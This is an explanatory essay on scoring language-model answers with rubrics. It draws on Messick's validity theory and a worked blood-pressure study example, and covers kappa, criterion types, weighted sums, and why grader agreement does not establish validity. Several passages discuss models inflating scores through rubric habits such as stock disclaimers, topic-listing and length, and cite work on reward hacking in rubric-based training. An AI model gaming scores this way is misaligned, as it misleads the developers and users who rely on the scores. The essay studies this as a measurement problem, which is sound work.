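# Construct-irrelevant variance and the preference for checkable criteria in rubrics for AI outputs

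## How rubrics score AI answers and what different criteria check

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, medical schools use them to examine students, and AI developers now use them to score what language models write. Each criterion describes one thing that a good answer contains or avoids. A grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the points add up to a score. Developers use these scores to compare models and to train them.

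A rubric is of little use if two graders apply it to the same answer and reach different verdicts. Agreement is easier on some criteria than others: almost anyone can tell whether an answer mentions a confidence interval, but far fewer people can tell whether its conclusion follows from its data. Rubric writers who need consistent grading therefore have a reason to prefer the easy criteria, and the score may then become a worse measure of the quality it was meant to reflect. This can happen in two ways, long recognized in educational testing, which the psychologist Samuel Messick called construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance.

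### Why open-ended work needs a rubric

Some AI answers need no rubric, because a computer can compare the solution to a maths problem with the known result or run a program against a set of tests. A legal memo or a piece of medical advice cannot be checked this way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the quality of an open-ended answer depends on several things at once, including factual correctness, completeness, relevance and safety.

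A grader can give an AI answer a holistic rating, which is a single overall judgement made without adding up criteria. This is quick, but a score of 4 out of 7 doesn't tell a developer why the answer earned it. Rubrics break the judgement into separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to educational measurement and defines a rubric for language models by four properties: its criteria are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of grading, gives practical reasons for scoring criteria separately. Separate scoring reduces the halo effect, where a good impression in one respect affects the verdict on another. It also shows researchers which criteria graders disagree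 about and gives developers a list of what the model got wrong.

PRBench, a set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks from Scale AI, is a good example of the format. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write the tasks, each with its own rubric of 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to +10. In one task, a lawyer asks how to defend a client whom New Hampshire has charged with felony wiretapping for filming a police officer. An answer gains points for citing a particular federal case on the right to record the police, and for arguing that an officer on duty in a public place has no reasonable expectation of privacy. It loses points for mentioning a case that the rubric's author considered a distraction.

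The professionals had to make each criterion cover exactly one aspect of the answer and include everything a grader would need. A majority of readers also had to be able to agree on whether an answer met it. *Xpertbench* (2026), another benchmark of expert tasks, has a similar rule. Language models draft its rubrics and experts then rework them. Most have 15 to 40 checkpoints, which a grader can label true or false without ambiguity.

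### From verdicts to a score

Experts are slow and expensive, so a language model usually grades the answers. Researchers call this model a judge, or often a verifier in papers on training. The judge receives the user's question, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met, generally with a sentence of explanation.

Designs differ in how much of the rubric the judge sees at once. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office and professional work, the judge sees only one criterion at a time, so it cannot let a strength on one criterion make up for a failure on another. Mahmoud and colleagues show the judge all the criteria for a question together. When they graded each criterion separately on a set of medical answers, the judges' agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so this choice may matter less than it seems.

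The instructions to the judge matter more, because they determine what counts as met. Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt requires an answer to satisfy every part of a multi-part criterion, but only one of any examples given after "such as". *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) has the judge go by meaning rather than keywords and ignore any weakness outside the criterion at hand. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbids the judge to add criteria. The KWBench judge passes an answer that addresses the substance of a criterion "even if imperfectly". Most of these rules keep the judge's general opinion of the answer out of the verdict. They also leave the judge no way to record a serious error that no criterion covers.

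A program then combines the verdicts. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $x_j$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The score is the normalised weighted sum:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j x_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An answer can be scored by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Eat Your Precision* and remark that it mainly measures whether the requested content is present. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research everyday questions, scores each task the same way and then averages over tasks, so a task with thirty criteria counts no more than one with ten.

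Researchers handle negative weights differently. Suppose a rubric has two desirable items worth 6 and 4 points and one error worth −5, and an answer contains the first item but also commits the error. Akyürek and colleagues subtract the penalty and divide by the sum of the positive weights, which gives (6 − 5)/10, or 0.1. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for avoiding an error and divide by the sum of all the weights, ignoring sign, which gives 6/15, or 0.4. Because the same judgments about the same answer can produce different scores, scores from benchmarks that use different formulas cannot be compared directly.

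Under either formula, points are interchangeable, so two points for naming a statistical test count as much as two points for understanding what the test can prove.

### Measuring whether graders agree

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different graders score the same answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each label the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal.

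| | Second doctor: abnormal | Second doctor: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First doctor: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The doctors agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, so raw agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen even if neither looked at the recordings. The first doctor says "abnormal" 30% of the time and the second 45% of the time. If they handed out their labels at random at those rates, they would both say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and both say "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 of cases, which comes to 0.52. Cohen's kappa takes this chance agreement, $p_e$, away from the observed agreement, $p_o$, and divides by the most that was left to gain:

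$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters a good deal for rubrics because many criteria are met by nearly every answer. Suppose two graders check whether 20 medical answers advise seeing a doctor. Both say yes for 16 answers, both say no for one, and they split on three. Raw agreement is again 0.85. One grader said yes 18 times and the other 17 times, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.78, and kappa falls to about 0.32. The graders have shown very little ability to pick out the few answers that lack the advice.

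Measured figures for AI judges fall in between. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models grade research reports by three AI systems, and the two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.53. On PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues compared AI judges with pairs of human experts over 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and the better judge models agreed with the experts at about 0.60. By this measure a cheap model can stand in for a second expert, so Akyürek and colleagues chose one of the cheaper models as their judge.

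### Four kinds of criterion

How easily graders agree depends on what they have to check. A criterion is highly checkable when a grader can settle it from the answer and the text of the rubric, without expertise or outside research. Mahmoud and colleagues sort criteria by what the judge must do, and they put tests of correctness in the same class as prohibitions. Separating those two gives four kinds of criteria, listed here from those that usually take the least work to those that usually take the most.

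A mention criterion requires only that the answer name a topic, regardless of what it says about the topic. *RuACT* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, gives a simple example in its instructions to the judge, where the answer "Apples are red" meets the criterion "Mentions apples". "Apples are blue" would meet it too. Criteria that ask for lists are a borderline case. A grader can match words and phrases to check that an answer names at least two of six payment tactics spelled out in the rubric. But to check that an answer "lists at least three symptoms" of a disease, when the rubric supplies no list, the grader has to know which items are symptoms. Criteria that assess depth are also borderline. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* has the judge separate superficial mention of a topic from adequate and strong treatment of it, which takes more than spotting a word.

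An assertion criterion requires the answer to make a particular claim. One example from Mahmoud and colleagues requires the answer to state that blood plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The grader must read a whole sentence and compare its meaning with the rubric, but still doesn't need to know physiology, because the rubric supplies the fact. If the rubric is wrong, a careful grader will reward the wrong claim.

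A criterion worded "correctly states that X" usually tests no more than one worded "states that X". Ryu and colleagues had a model sort criteria by type, and they instructed it to treat a criterion as a content requirement even when a word like "correctly" is attached to the specific fact required. For example, one PRBench criterion requires that the answer "correctly defines" a bank's liquidity ratio, but it also gives the formula, so the grader only has to compare the answer with it. Without the formula, the grader would need to know banking.

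Mention and assertion criteria are both presence-based because an answer meets them by containing certain content. They account for most of the weight in the rubric collections that Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

A soundness criterion leaves the grader to decide whether a claim, inference or recommendation is right. Examples are "the recommended dose is safe for this patient" and "the conclusion follows from the evidence". The rubric does not contain the answer, so the grader has to know it or work it out. Rao and Callison-Burch found signs of this difficulty when they sorted their criteria by keyword. Their two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% for criteria about enumeration and depth.

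Rubric writers can often convert a soundness criterion into an assertion criterion by working out the correct answer in advance. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) approves of a rubric that supplies the full list of email addresses a model should have extracted from a text, and rejects one that awards ten points if the totals of thirty invoices "are correct". Tools can also help during grading. The KWBench judge can run code to verify a calculation, which turns some questions of soundness into routine checks. Neither remedy helps much when the possible mistakes are too varied to list beforehand.

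An answer meets an absence criterion by avoiding something. The grader has to read the whole answer, because one violation anywhere means the criterion is not met. Some absence criteria are trivial to meet. An answer that says only "Apples are red" meets "Does not mention strawberries", and so does a blank page, which may be why *RuACT* records every criterion as not met when it can extract no usable answer. Others are among the hardest criteria to grade. "Contains no medically incorrect statements" is both a soundness criterion and an absence criterion, so the grader has to judge whether every claim in the answer is correct.

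Two kinds of criteria are borderline. The first asks for one thing and forbids another, such as "recommends exercise without promising weight loss". Ryu and colleagues class these as absence-based, even when the prohibition is a single clause. The second is a prohibition reworded as a mention with a negative weight. PRBench does this throughout, so its graders always look for the presence of a good or bad feature. The rewording makes the verdict easier to record, but a grader looking for "a misleading claim" still has to know which claims mislead.

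### Two answers with the same score

An example shows how these kinds of criteria work together. A doctor measures patients' blood pressure once and recruits twenty with high readings. All twenty take a new drug for eight weeks, after which their average reading is lower. There is no comparison group. The doctor asks an AI model how to analyse the data and whether the drug works.

A paired test compares each patient's second reading with the first and indicates whether the average change is larger than chance would explain, but not what caused it. According to *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials*, a review of trials in chronic disease, a before-and-after comparison within one group cannot distinguish the effect of the treatment from other effects.

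Regression to the mean is an obvious rival explanation in this case. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and a patient whose usual reading is 138 may show 150 on a bad morning. Choosing patients by one high reading picks out many people on bad mornings, and most of them will have a lower reading next time with or without a drug. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* says that comparisons within a single group fail to account for regression to the mean.

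Blood pressure can fall substantially during a trial even in patients who don't receive the treatment being tested. Beger, Rüegger and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a digital blood pressure coach on hypertension management*, tested a smartphone app in 23 German medical practices. Among patients who started with high systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers in a reading), the average fell from 152.6 to 137.4 mmHg in about four months in the app group, and from 152.6 to 137.7 in the control group, which did not have the app. The difference between the two changes was 0.2 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 in the app's favour to 3.5 against it. Both groups also received ordinary medical care, so the trial can't be used to determine how much of the shared fall was regression to the mean. However, pressure rose in both groups among patients who began with it well controlled,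 which suggests that regression to the mean played a part.

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, criticise trials that have a control group but still test each group against its own starting point instead of comparing the groups with each other. They calculate that with two groups this can produce a false positive up to half the time.

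Now suppose the model gives one of two answers. Answer A is long and thorough. It recommends a paired test, explains how to check that the differences between readings are normally distributed, asks for a confidence interval and an effect size (a measure of how big the change is), and notes that the study has no control group. It then concludes that the drug works. Answer B is a few lines long. It says that a paired test can show only that blood pressure changed, and that without a control group the doctor cannot conclude that the drug caused the fall.

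A plausible rubric has six criteria worth ten points in all.

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a paired test | Mention | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions normality | Mention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions a confidence interval | Mention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions effect size | Mention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the missing control group | Mention | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The conclusion is no stronger than the data support | Soundness | 3 | 0 | 3 |
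| Total | | 10 | 7 | 7 |

No grader has made an error here. Answer A mentions the missing control group, so a judge who follows the usual instructions must award the two points, even though the missing control group has no effect on the answer's conclusion. The rubric isn't carelessly designed either, since it gives the conclusion the most points. But the tie depends on the weights. If the conclusion were worth four points instead of three, Answer B would lead by 8 to 7 out of 11, and if it were worth two, Answer A would lead by 7 to 6 out of 9.

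Answer A's extra points are for things a competent analyst would want to report, so they have some value. But the doctor asked whether the drug works, and one answer says it does while the other says the study can't show whether it does. If both answers score 7 out of 10, it is unclear what the score measures.

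## Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance

Whether 7 out of 10 is a fair score for Answer A depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The score is about right for concluding that the answer covers most of the topics a statistician would raise, but much too high for concluding that a doctor can safely act on it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treats validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score and any action based on it. A rubric therefore has no validity of its own, and can support one claim but not another.

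Messick, who worked at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, objected to how testers judged validity. They had divided it into three types: whether the questions cover the subject, whether the scores predict some outcome, and whether the scores reflect an underlying quality. Evidence of any one type was enough for a test to pass. Messick folded the first two into the third, because neither good coverage nor a good correlation establishes what a score means. His argument applies to AI rubrics, many of which rely on coverage. Professionals write the criteria for PRBench and rework those for *Xpertbench*. Messick would accept their approval as evidence that the criteria are relevant, but not as sufficient evidence that the scores are valid.

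A construct is the underlying quality a test is meant to measure, such as clinical judgement or statistical understanding. Nobody can observe it directly, so testers infer it from performance. Messick insists that a score is only one indicator of the construct and never its definition. If a developer defines good medical advice as whatever scores well on a medical rubric, the rubric cannot be wrong, but its scores provide no information about whether advice is good in the ordinary sense.

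### Too narrow and too broad

An assessment can be too narrow, leaving out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. It can also be too broad, so that scores partly reflect something else, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. A driving test made up only of written questions has both problems, because it leaves out driving and lowers the scores of good drivers who read slowly. Messick says that both problems occur in every assessment, so the useful question is how far each one distorts the intended interpretation of the scores.

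Messick describes the irrelevant part as "excess reliable variance". Variance is the spread in a set of scores. Some of it comes from real differences in the construct, and some comes from random error, as when a tired grader misreads a sentence. Irrelevant variance is a third part. It is reliable in the sense that it recurs every time, which makes it look like a real difference in the construct.

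Suppose a rubric awards a tenth of its points for reminding the user to consult a professional. Two models give equally good advice, but only one includes the reminder, and it does so in every answer. Suppose also that random grading errors typically move the score of a single answer by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 400 questions most of these errors cancel, and the average moves by only about $0.2/\sqrt{400} = 0.01$. Adding questions or graders makes the score more precise, but the model that includes the reminder keeps its 0.1 advantage.

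Messick's examples of irrelevant variance include "response sets", which are habits of answering the same way whatever the question, such as agreeing with every statement on a questionnaire. A stock disclaimer in an AI output is much like a response set, because it also appears regardless of the question.

In the 1990s many educators hoped to avoid both threats by replacing multiple-choice questions with realistic tasks, which they recommended as "authentic" and "direct." In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, Messick (1992) explains that calling an assessment "authentic" implies that it leaves out nothing important, while calling it "direct" implies that it includes nothing irrelevant. He treats both as claims that still need evidence.

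Benchmarks built from professional work are also meant to be authentic, but only their questions are realistic, and the score depends on the rubric's criteria. A lawyer's question about a wiretapping charge is closer to legal practice than a multiple-choice item. Answering it can take a great deal of legal judgement, yet the rubric may give points only for naming the right cases.

Realistic tasks also contain clues. Messick warns that people use contextual clues to handle complex situations, and that it matters whether those clues are relevant to the construct. If the doctor's message says that the blood pressure study had no comparison group, an answer can earn two points for "mentions the missing control group" by repeating what the doctor wrote.

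### Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness

Construct-irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge written in needlessly hard prose, which gives poor readers and people with limited English scores that understate what they know. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when careless wording gives away the correct option or the material happens to be familiar. Some students will already know the passage in a reading test, and a musician may have practised the piece in a sight-reading exam for months, so that his performance overstates his ability to sight-read.

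Rubrics tend to resemble one another, so a model that has been exposed to enough of them, or trained on scores derived from them, can learn to list limitations, offer alternatives and name the standard methods even when it has not understood the question. Each of these may be useful in an answer, but the score rises with the model's exposure to rubrics, and readers take it to reflect expertise in medicine or law.

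Length affects scores less directly. Few criteria ask for a long answer, but a long answer mentions more topics and so has more chances to meet criteria that check only whether a topic is mentioned. Answer A gets three of its seven points this way, for normality, the confidence interval and the effect size. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since thorough answers are often longer. It becomes construct-irrelevant easiness when the extra topics don't help the person asking.

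Two answers with the same content can score differently because of their formatting. A judge looking for "recommends follow-up within two weeks" will find it quickly under a heading that reads "Follow-up", but may overlook it in the middle of a paragraph. The heading should affect the score if the construct includes how fast a busy nurse can find the instruction, but not if the construct is only the quality of the medical advice.

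A criterion that names a technical term causes irrelevant difficulty. An answer might describe regression to the mean correctly, in words a patient could follow, without using the term. A judge that looks for the phrase will mark the criterion as not met. Instructions to go by meaning, like those in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, should prevent some of these errors, but only if the judge knows enough to recognise the idea.

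That condition is harder to meet when a correct answer takes an unexpected form. An answer to the doctor might recommend subtracting each patient's first reading from the second and running a one-sample t-test on the differences. This is equivalent to a paired t-test, but a judge with a weak grasp of statistics may withhold the two points for "mentions a paired test".

A different problem arises if the answer is that no test is worth running on these data, with an explanation of how to recruit a control group instead. The judge would be right to mark the paired test as missing. The fault is in the rubric, which underrepresents the construct because its author did not foresee this kind of good answer.

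A low score can therefore mean that a model gives worse advice, or that it gives equally good advice in a form that gets no credit under the rubric. Messick makes the same distinction about the harm tests can do. A low score that reflects a real weakness may have painful consequences, and how to handle them is a question of policy. But if the consequences come from something missing from the test or something irrelevant in it, the measurement is at fault and the tester is responsible.

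### An answer, a model or a training checkpoint

Variance is a property of a set of scores, and the set depends on what developers use a rubric to compare. They compare different answers to the same question, different finished models, or checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at different stages of its training. The construct differs among these uses, so the variance that counts as irrelevant also differs.

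The difference is clearest with memorised text. Suppose a model has memorised a textbook paragraph on before-and-after studies and reproduces it for the doctor. The doctor gets the same advice as if the model had worked it out, but the answer is misleading evidence about the model, because a reader will expect equally good advice on cases that no textbook covers. Messick's familiar reading passage has the same defect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists this kind of contamination among the reasons to distrust benchmark results, and cites studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores drastically. Names have no bearing on arithmetic, so a large shift suggests that something besides arithmetical ability contributed to the original score.

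When a rubric is used to compare checkpoints of one model, the construct is usually improvement, and any habit the model had throughout training cancels out. If every checkpoint ends every answer with a reminder to see a doctor, the reminder adds the same amount to each score and cannot make the model appear to improve. It would, however, distort a comparison with another company's model that lacks the habit. Length may distort comparisons between checkpoints but barely affect those between finished models. Two finished models may write answers of similar length, while a single model's answers grow steadily longer during training and its scores rise with them. Evidence that a rubric ranks finished models sensibly is therefore not enough to show that it can track a model through training.

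Whether a factor contaminates a score also depends on the score's purpose. Messick notes that reading skill stops being a contaminant if the tester only wants to predict success in a job that requires reading. Similarly, a company predicting which of two answers its users will choose can legitimately count headings and a friendly tone if users respond to them. But it cannot then describe the same score as a measure of medical soundness.

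### When points should not add up

A rubric can combine verdicts badly even when all its criteria are relevant and its judge makes no mistakes. The structural aspect of validity, one of six aspects Messick distinguishes, concerns this step. A scoring scheme should combine its parts the way they combine in the construct. Following the psychologist Jane Loevinger, Messick calls this structural fidelity.

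A plain sum is compensatory, meaning that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Messick's example is a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Strong algebra skills can offset weak ones in the total score, but a student who lacks a skill that calculus depends on will struggle in calculus, whatever else he can do. Messick points out that the testing theorist Michael Kane, who had analysed such a test in detail, never examined this property of the total. Messick mentions two alternatives, separate cut-off scores for different skills or a minimum requirement on each prerequisite, but leaves open whether they would place students better.

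The blood pressure rubric has the same difficulty. Take only two of its criteria, the mention of the missing control group, worth two points, and the conclusion, worth three. A reasonable person might value the four possible combinations like this:

| | Conclusion fits the data | Conclusion is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the missing control group | 5 | 0 |
| Does not mention it | 3 | 0 |

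By these values, the mention is worth two points when the conclusion respects it and nothing when the conclusion ignores it. No weighted sum can reproduce the table, whatever its weights, because it adds the same amount for the mention in both columns. The rubric correctly gives 5 and 3 in the left column, but it gives 2 and 0 in the right, where Answer A wrongly receives the 2. A penalty for overstated conclusions does not help, because it lowers both scores in the right column equally and leaves the gap between them.

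Someone might dispute the zeros because a careful reader could notice the remark about the control group and discount the conclusion, which would give the remark some value. Someone else might argue that the remark makes matters worse by making bad advice seem cautious. On either view, the remark's value depends on whether the conclusion is right, so adding up separate points for each gives the wrong score.

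Heavier weights can at least stop an answer with the wrong conclusion from winning. The other criteria in the full rubric total seven points, so the conclusion would need more than seven, over half of all the points, to guarantee that any answer with a justified conclusion beats any answer without one. When several criteria are critical, the ordinary criteria get an even smaller share. Suppose an answer must meet $k$ critical criteria, and failing any one of them should put it below every answer that meets them all. Each critical criterion must then weigh more than all the ordinary criteria together, which leaves the ordinary criteria less than $1/(k+1)$ of the total. With four critical criteria, they would have less than a fifth of the points, and the score would hardly distinguish one acceptable answer from another.

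Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, make a similar argument about fiction. A character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, the logic constrains the tone, and the tone affects the theme, so a weighted sum of separate marks misses how the elements work together, whatever the weights. They also say that such a sum assumes the dimensions are conditionally independent, which overstates the case. A sum assumes that each strength has the same value regardless of the others, but it is compatible with any pattern of strengths and weaknesses occurring together. Their experiment trains a small model on about 100 expert explanations and measures how sensitive the model becomes to literary constraints. It does not compare a summed score with any other, so it does not test their argument. They report that their team first tried a detailed tree of separate annotations and abandoned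 it, which is suggestive but hard to generalise from.

Their argument also doesn't apply to every kind of question. If a family asks for six things to do in Lisbon with small children, each good suggestion helps regardless of the others, and one poor suggestion does little harm. Adding up points works well for that construct but badly for a diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis can make a correct list of treatments useless.

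A rubric author could write the dependence into a single criterion, such as "mentions the missing control group and limits the conclusion accordingly". But many authors, including PRBench's, limit each criterion to one aspect, so this would break their own rule. Under that rule, any relationship between the parts has to be represented in the scoring formula, and a plain sum can't represent it.

### Where the construct ends

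Calling something irrelevant means claiming that it lies outside the construct, and people disagree about where a construct's boundaries are. Messick calls the issue "tricky and contentious" and gives the example of communicating mathematical ideas. This ability seems irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, because a student may understand a proof and explain it poorly. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had set schools a broader goal, which it called mathematical power, and communication was an essential part of it.

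Whether clarity is a source of construct-irrelevant variance in scores for expert advice depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures the quality of the advice, clarity seems to belong, because a doctor who cannot follow an explanation of regression to the mean has not received much help. If a developer reads it as a measure of how much statistics the model knows, rewarding clarity inflates the scores of fluent models and lowers those of clumsy ones. Both readings are legitimate, but the developer has to score clarity separately to support both. Even where clarity belongs to the construct, adding it to the total may be a mistake, because clear writing makes correct advice more useful but wrong advice more dangerous.

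Since people choose their constructs, a developer could answer any complaint by widening the definition. If critics say that a rubric favours long answers, the developer can reply that thoroughness was part of quality all along. Messick guards against this by treating each suspected contaminant as a rival explanation of the scores and asking which explanation has better evidence and arguments. The developer would then have to show that the extra material helps the people who ask the questions. The defence is also more convincing if the developer described the construct before seeing which models did well.

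A single criterion can both underrepresent a construct and introduce construct-irrelevant variance. For example, "Mentions the missing control group" is a proxy for understanding what a study without a control group can show. It leaves out most of that understanding, including why the missing group weakens the conclusion. A model can also meet it through a general habit of listing limitations, which has little to do with understanding the study. Rewording the criterion to fix one problem may leave the other in place.

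Weights also connect the two faults, because the criteria's shares of the score must add up to 100%. Adding a two-point criterion, "recommends consulting a statistician", to the ten-point rubric lowers the conclusion's share from 30% to 25%. The rubric still includes the conclusion, but enough such additions would have nearly the same effect as deleting it.

The damage depends on which answers meet the new criterion. If both answers recommend a statistician, both rise from 7/10 to 9/12 and remain tied, but both would now clear a pass mark of 0.72 that they missed before. If only Answer A, which has the unjustified conclusion, recommends one, it wins by 9/12 to 7/12.

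Zou and Xu go further and say that no rubric with a finite number of dimensions can, even in principle, fully represent its construct. They have creative work in mind, where a story may succeed in a way that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria, and they credit the underlying idea to Messick. The claim is plausible for fiction and probably holds for much professional advice, but it is of little use for criticizing a particular rubric because it applies to all of them. Messick had already granted that both threats are present in all assessments, which would include an expert's holistic rating. The expert can notice an unexpected merit but may be tired or may overestimate his knowledge of the subject.

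Underrepresentation comes in degrees, however, and the differences matter. If the criterion about the conclusion is removed from the blood pressure rubric, Answer A scores 7/7 and Answer B scores 4/7. If it is restored, they tie. If a passing mark requires a justified conclusion, only Answer B can pass. All three versions leave things out, yet they rank the answers in three different ways. A charge of underrepresentation is convincing when a critic can name the missing part, explain why it matters for the intended use, and produce two answers that differ in that part but receive the same score. A rubric that omits the history of the t-test is also incomplete, but the omission would not matter to anyone interpreting the doctor's answers.

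A developer can also accept the charge of underrepresentation and claim less for the score. If the score is described as "coverage of recommended topics", it no longer claims to measure conclusions, so omitting them is not a flaw. This narrower description is accurate, but it gives a hospital much less reason to choose the model with the highest score.

### Whether the ideas apply to language models

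Messick wrote about people, so it is reasonable to doubt that his concepts apply to AI models. Psychologists compare large numbers of people who differ in fairly stable ways, whereas AI developers compare a modest number of models, many of them closely related. A single model may also give both a good and a bad answer to the same question. Words like "ability" and "understanding" carry expectations, formed from experience with people, that a model may not meet.

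Messick's definitions deal with part of this objection. He uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance, and he says that scores can describe groups, situations, objects and institutions as well as people. His examples include measures of the quality of artistic products. An AI answer is also a product, so we can ask whether a rubric score reflects its quality without a theory of how the model works. Messick also remarks that people use student portfolios to draw conclusions both about the work and about the student's knowledge and skills, and that each conclusion needs its own support. His framework applies to AI straightforwardly when the conclusions are about the work, but conclusions about the model are harder to defend.

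Kearns shows how the harder inference can go wrong. Psychologists often use latent factor models, which attribute correlations between test scores to a few hidden abilities. When researchers applied these models to benchmark results, the abilities they extracted were often little more than proxies for the language model's size (its number of adjustable parameters). Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, a pattern with no equivalent in human populations. Kearns built an alternative in which size influences abilities, which in turn influence scores, along with measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than the psychologists' model and removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a competing method from computer science.

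Kearns's results count against borrowing the psychologists' statistics unchanged, but not against asking what a score measures, as Kearns himself set out to do. They also don't make size a contaminant like a stock disclaimer, since a larger model may really be better at law, and in Kearns's statistical model size affects scores through ability. The mistake was to label a factor "reasoning" or "knowledge" when the data were not enough to distinguish it from size.

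Messick suggests that the most illuminating studies look at the processes behind a response, most simply by asking people to think aloud while they work. This kind of evidence is difficult to obtain from language models. A model readily generates explanations, but they may not describe how it reached its answer. Zou and Xu raise this doubt about models used as judges. They argue that a model may generate an eloquent explanation of why a passage is psychologically profound while its own predictions about text show little sensitivity to psychological realism. A developer who wants to say that a model has sound clinical judgement will therefore need evidence from its performance, ideally on unfamiliar cases where listing the usual topics earns no points.

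## Why agreement between graders does not establish validity

The evidence developers offer most often is agreement between graders, which Akyürek and colleagues used to justify a cheap judge for PRBench. But graders can agree because they all reward the same stock phrases or all miss the same mistake. A little algebra shows how much agreement and validity can differ.

### The parts of a score

Let an answer's score $X$ be the sum of three parts:

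$$X = C + I + E$$

Here $C$ reflects the construct, $I$ is the systematic irrelevant part and $E$ is random error, which takes a new value each time someone grades the answer. Assume for now that the parts are uncorrelated, so that their variances add up:

$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2$$

When a second grader scores the same answers, $C$ and $I$ stay the same and only $E$ changes. The correlation between the two sets of scores is a common measure of reliability (kappa does a similar job for single verdicts), and it equals the share of the variance that stays the same:

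$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_I^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

The irrelevant part raises reliability just as much as the construct does.

No single number captures validity in Messick's sense, but the correlation between the score and the construct is a fair summary of how closely one follows the other. Only $C$ contributes to their covariance, which is therefore $\sigma_C^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

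$$r_{XC} = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C \, \sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_X}$$

Since $\sigma_C^2$ cannot be larger than $\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_I^2$, it follows that

$$r_{XC} \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability thus sets a ceiling on the correlation with the construct, and scores reach the ceiling only if they contain no irrelevant variance.

In a hypothetical example, graders score the same answers with two rubrics. With the soundness rubric, they decide whether conclusions are right, which they find hard. With the mention rubric, they mostly check whether an answer names certain topics.

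| | Soundness rubric | Mention rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the construct | 60 | 35 |
| Irrelevant systematic variance | 10 | 55 |
| Random error variance | 30 | 10 |
| Reliability | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling on the correlation with the construct | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Actual correlation with the construct | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Switching from the soundness rubric to the mention rubric increases reliability, which raises the maximum possible correlation between the grades and the construct, but it lowers the actual correlation. A developer can calculate reliability from the grades alone but cannot observe the construct, so they may see only the improvement in reliability.

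Even with many graders, the mention rubric's correlation with the construct rises only to $\sqrt{35/90}$, or 0.62. A single grading with the soundness rubric does better, and many gradings would raise its correlation to 0.93. For any fixed rubric, reducing random error improves both reliability and validity, but validity can fall when a developer gains reliability by changing the rubric's criteria.

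Underrepresentation lowers the correlation further. Suppose $C$ in the mention rubric is knowledge of the right topics, which is only part of giving sound advice, and suppose it correlates at 0.8 with the full construct. If $I$ and $E$ are unrelated to the full construct, the correlations multiply, so the score correlates with sound advice at 0.8 × 0.59, or 0.47, even though its reliability is still 0.90.

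A defender of the mention rubric can fairly question the assumption that the parts are uncorrelated, since answers that name more topics may also tend to be better. If $I$ and $C$ correlate at 0.5 in the mention rubric, the score's correlation with the construct rises from 0.59 to 0.80, slightly above the soundness rubric's. But whether they correlate depends on the particular set of answers, and the pattern does not hold for Answers A and B. The developer cannot confirm it by checking agreement either, because reliability rises only from 0.90 to 0.93.

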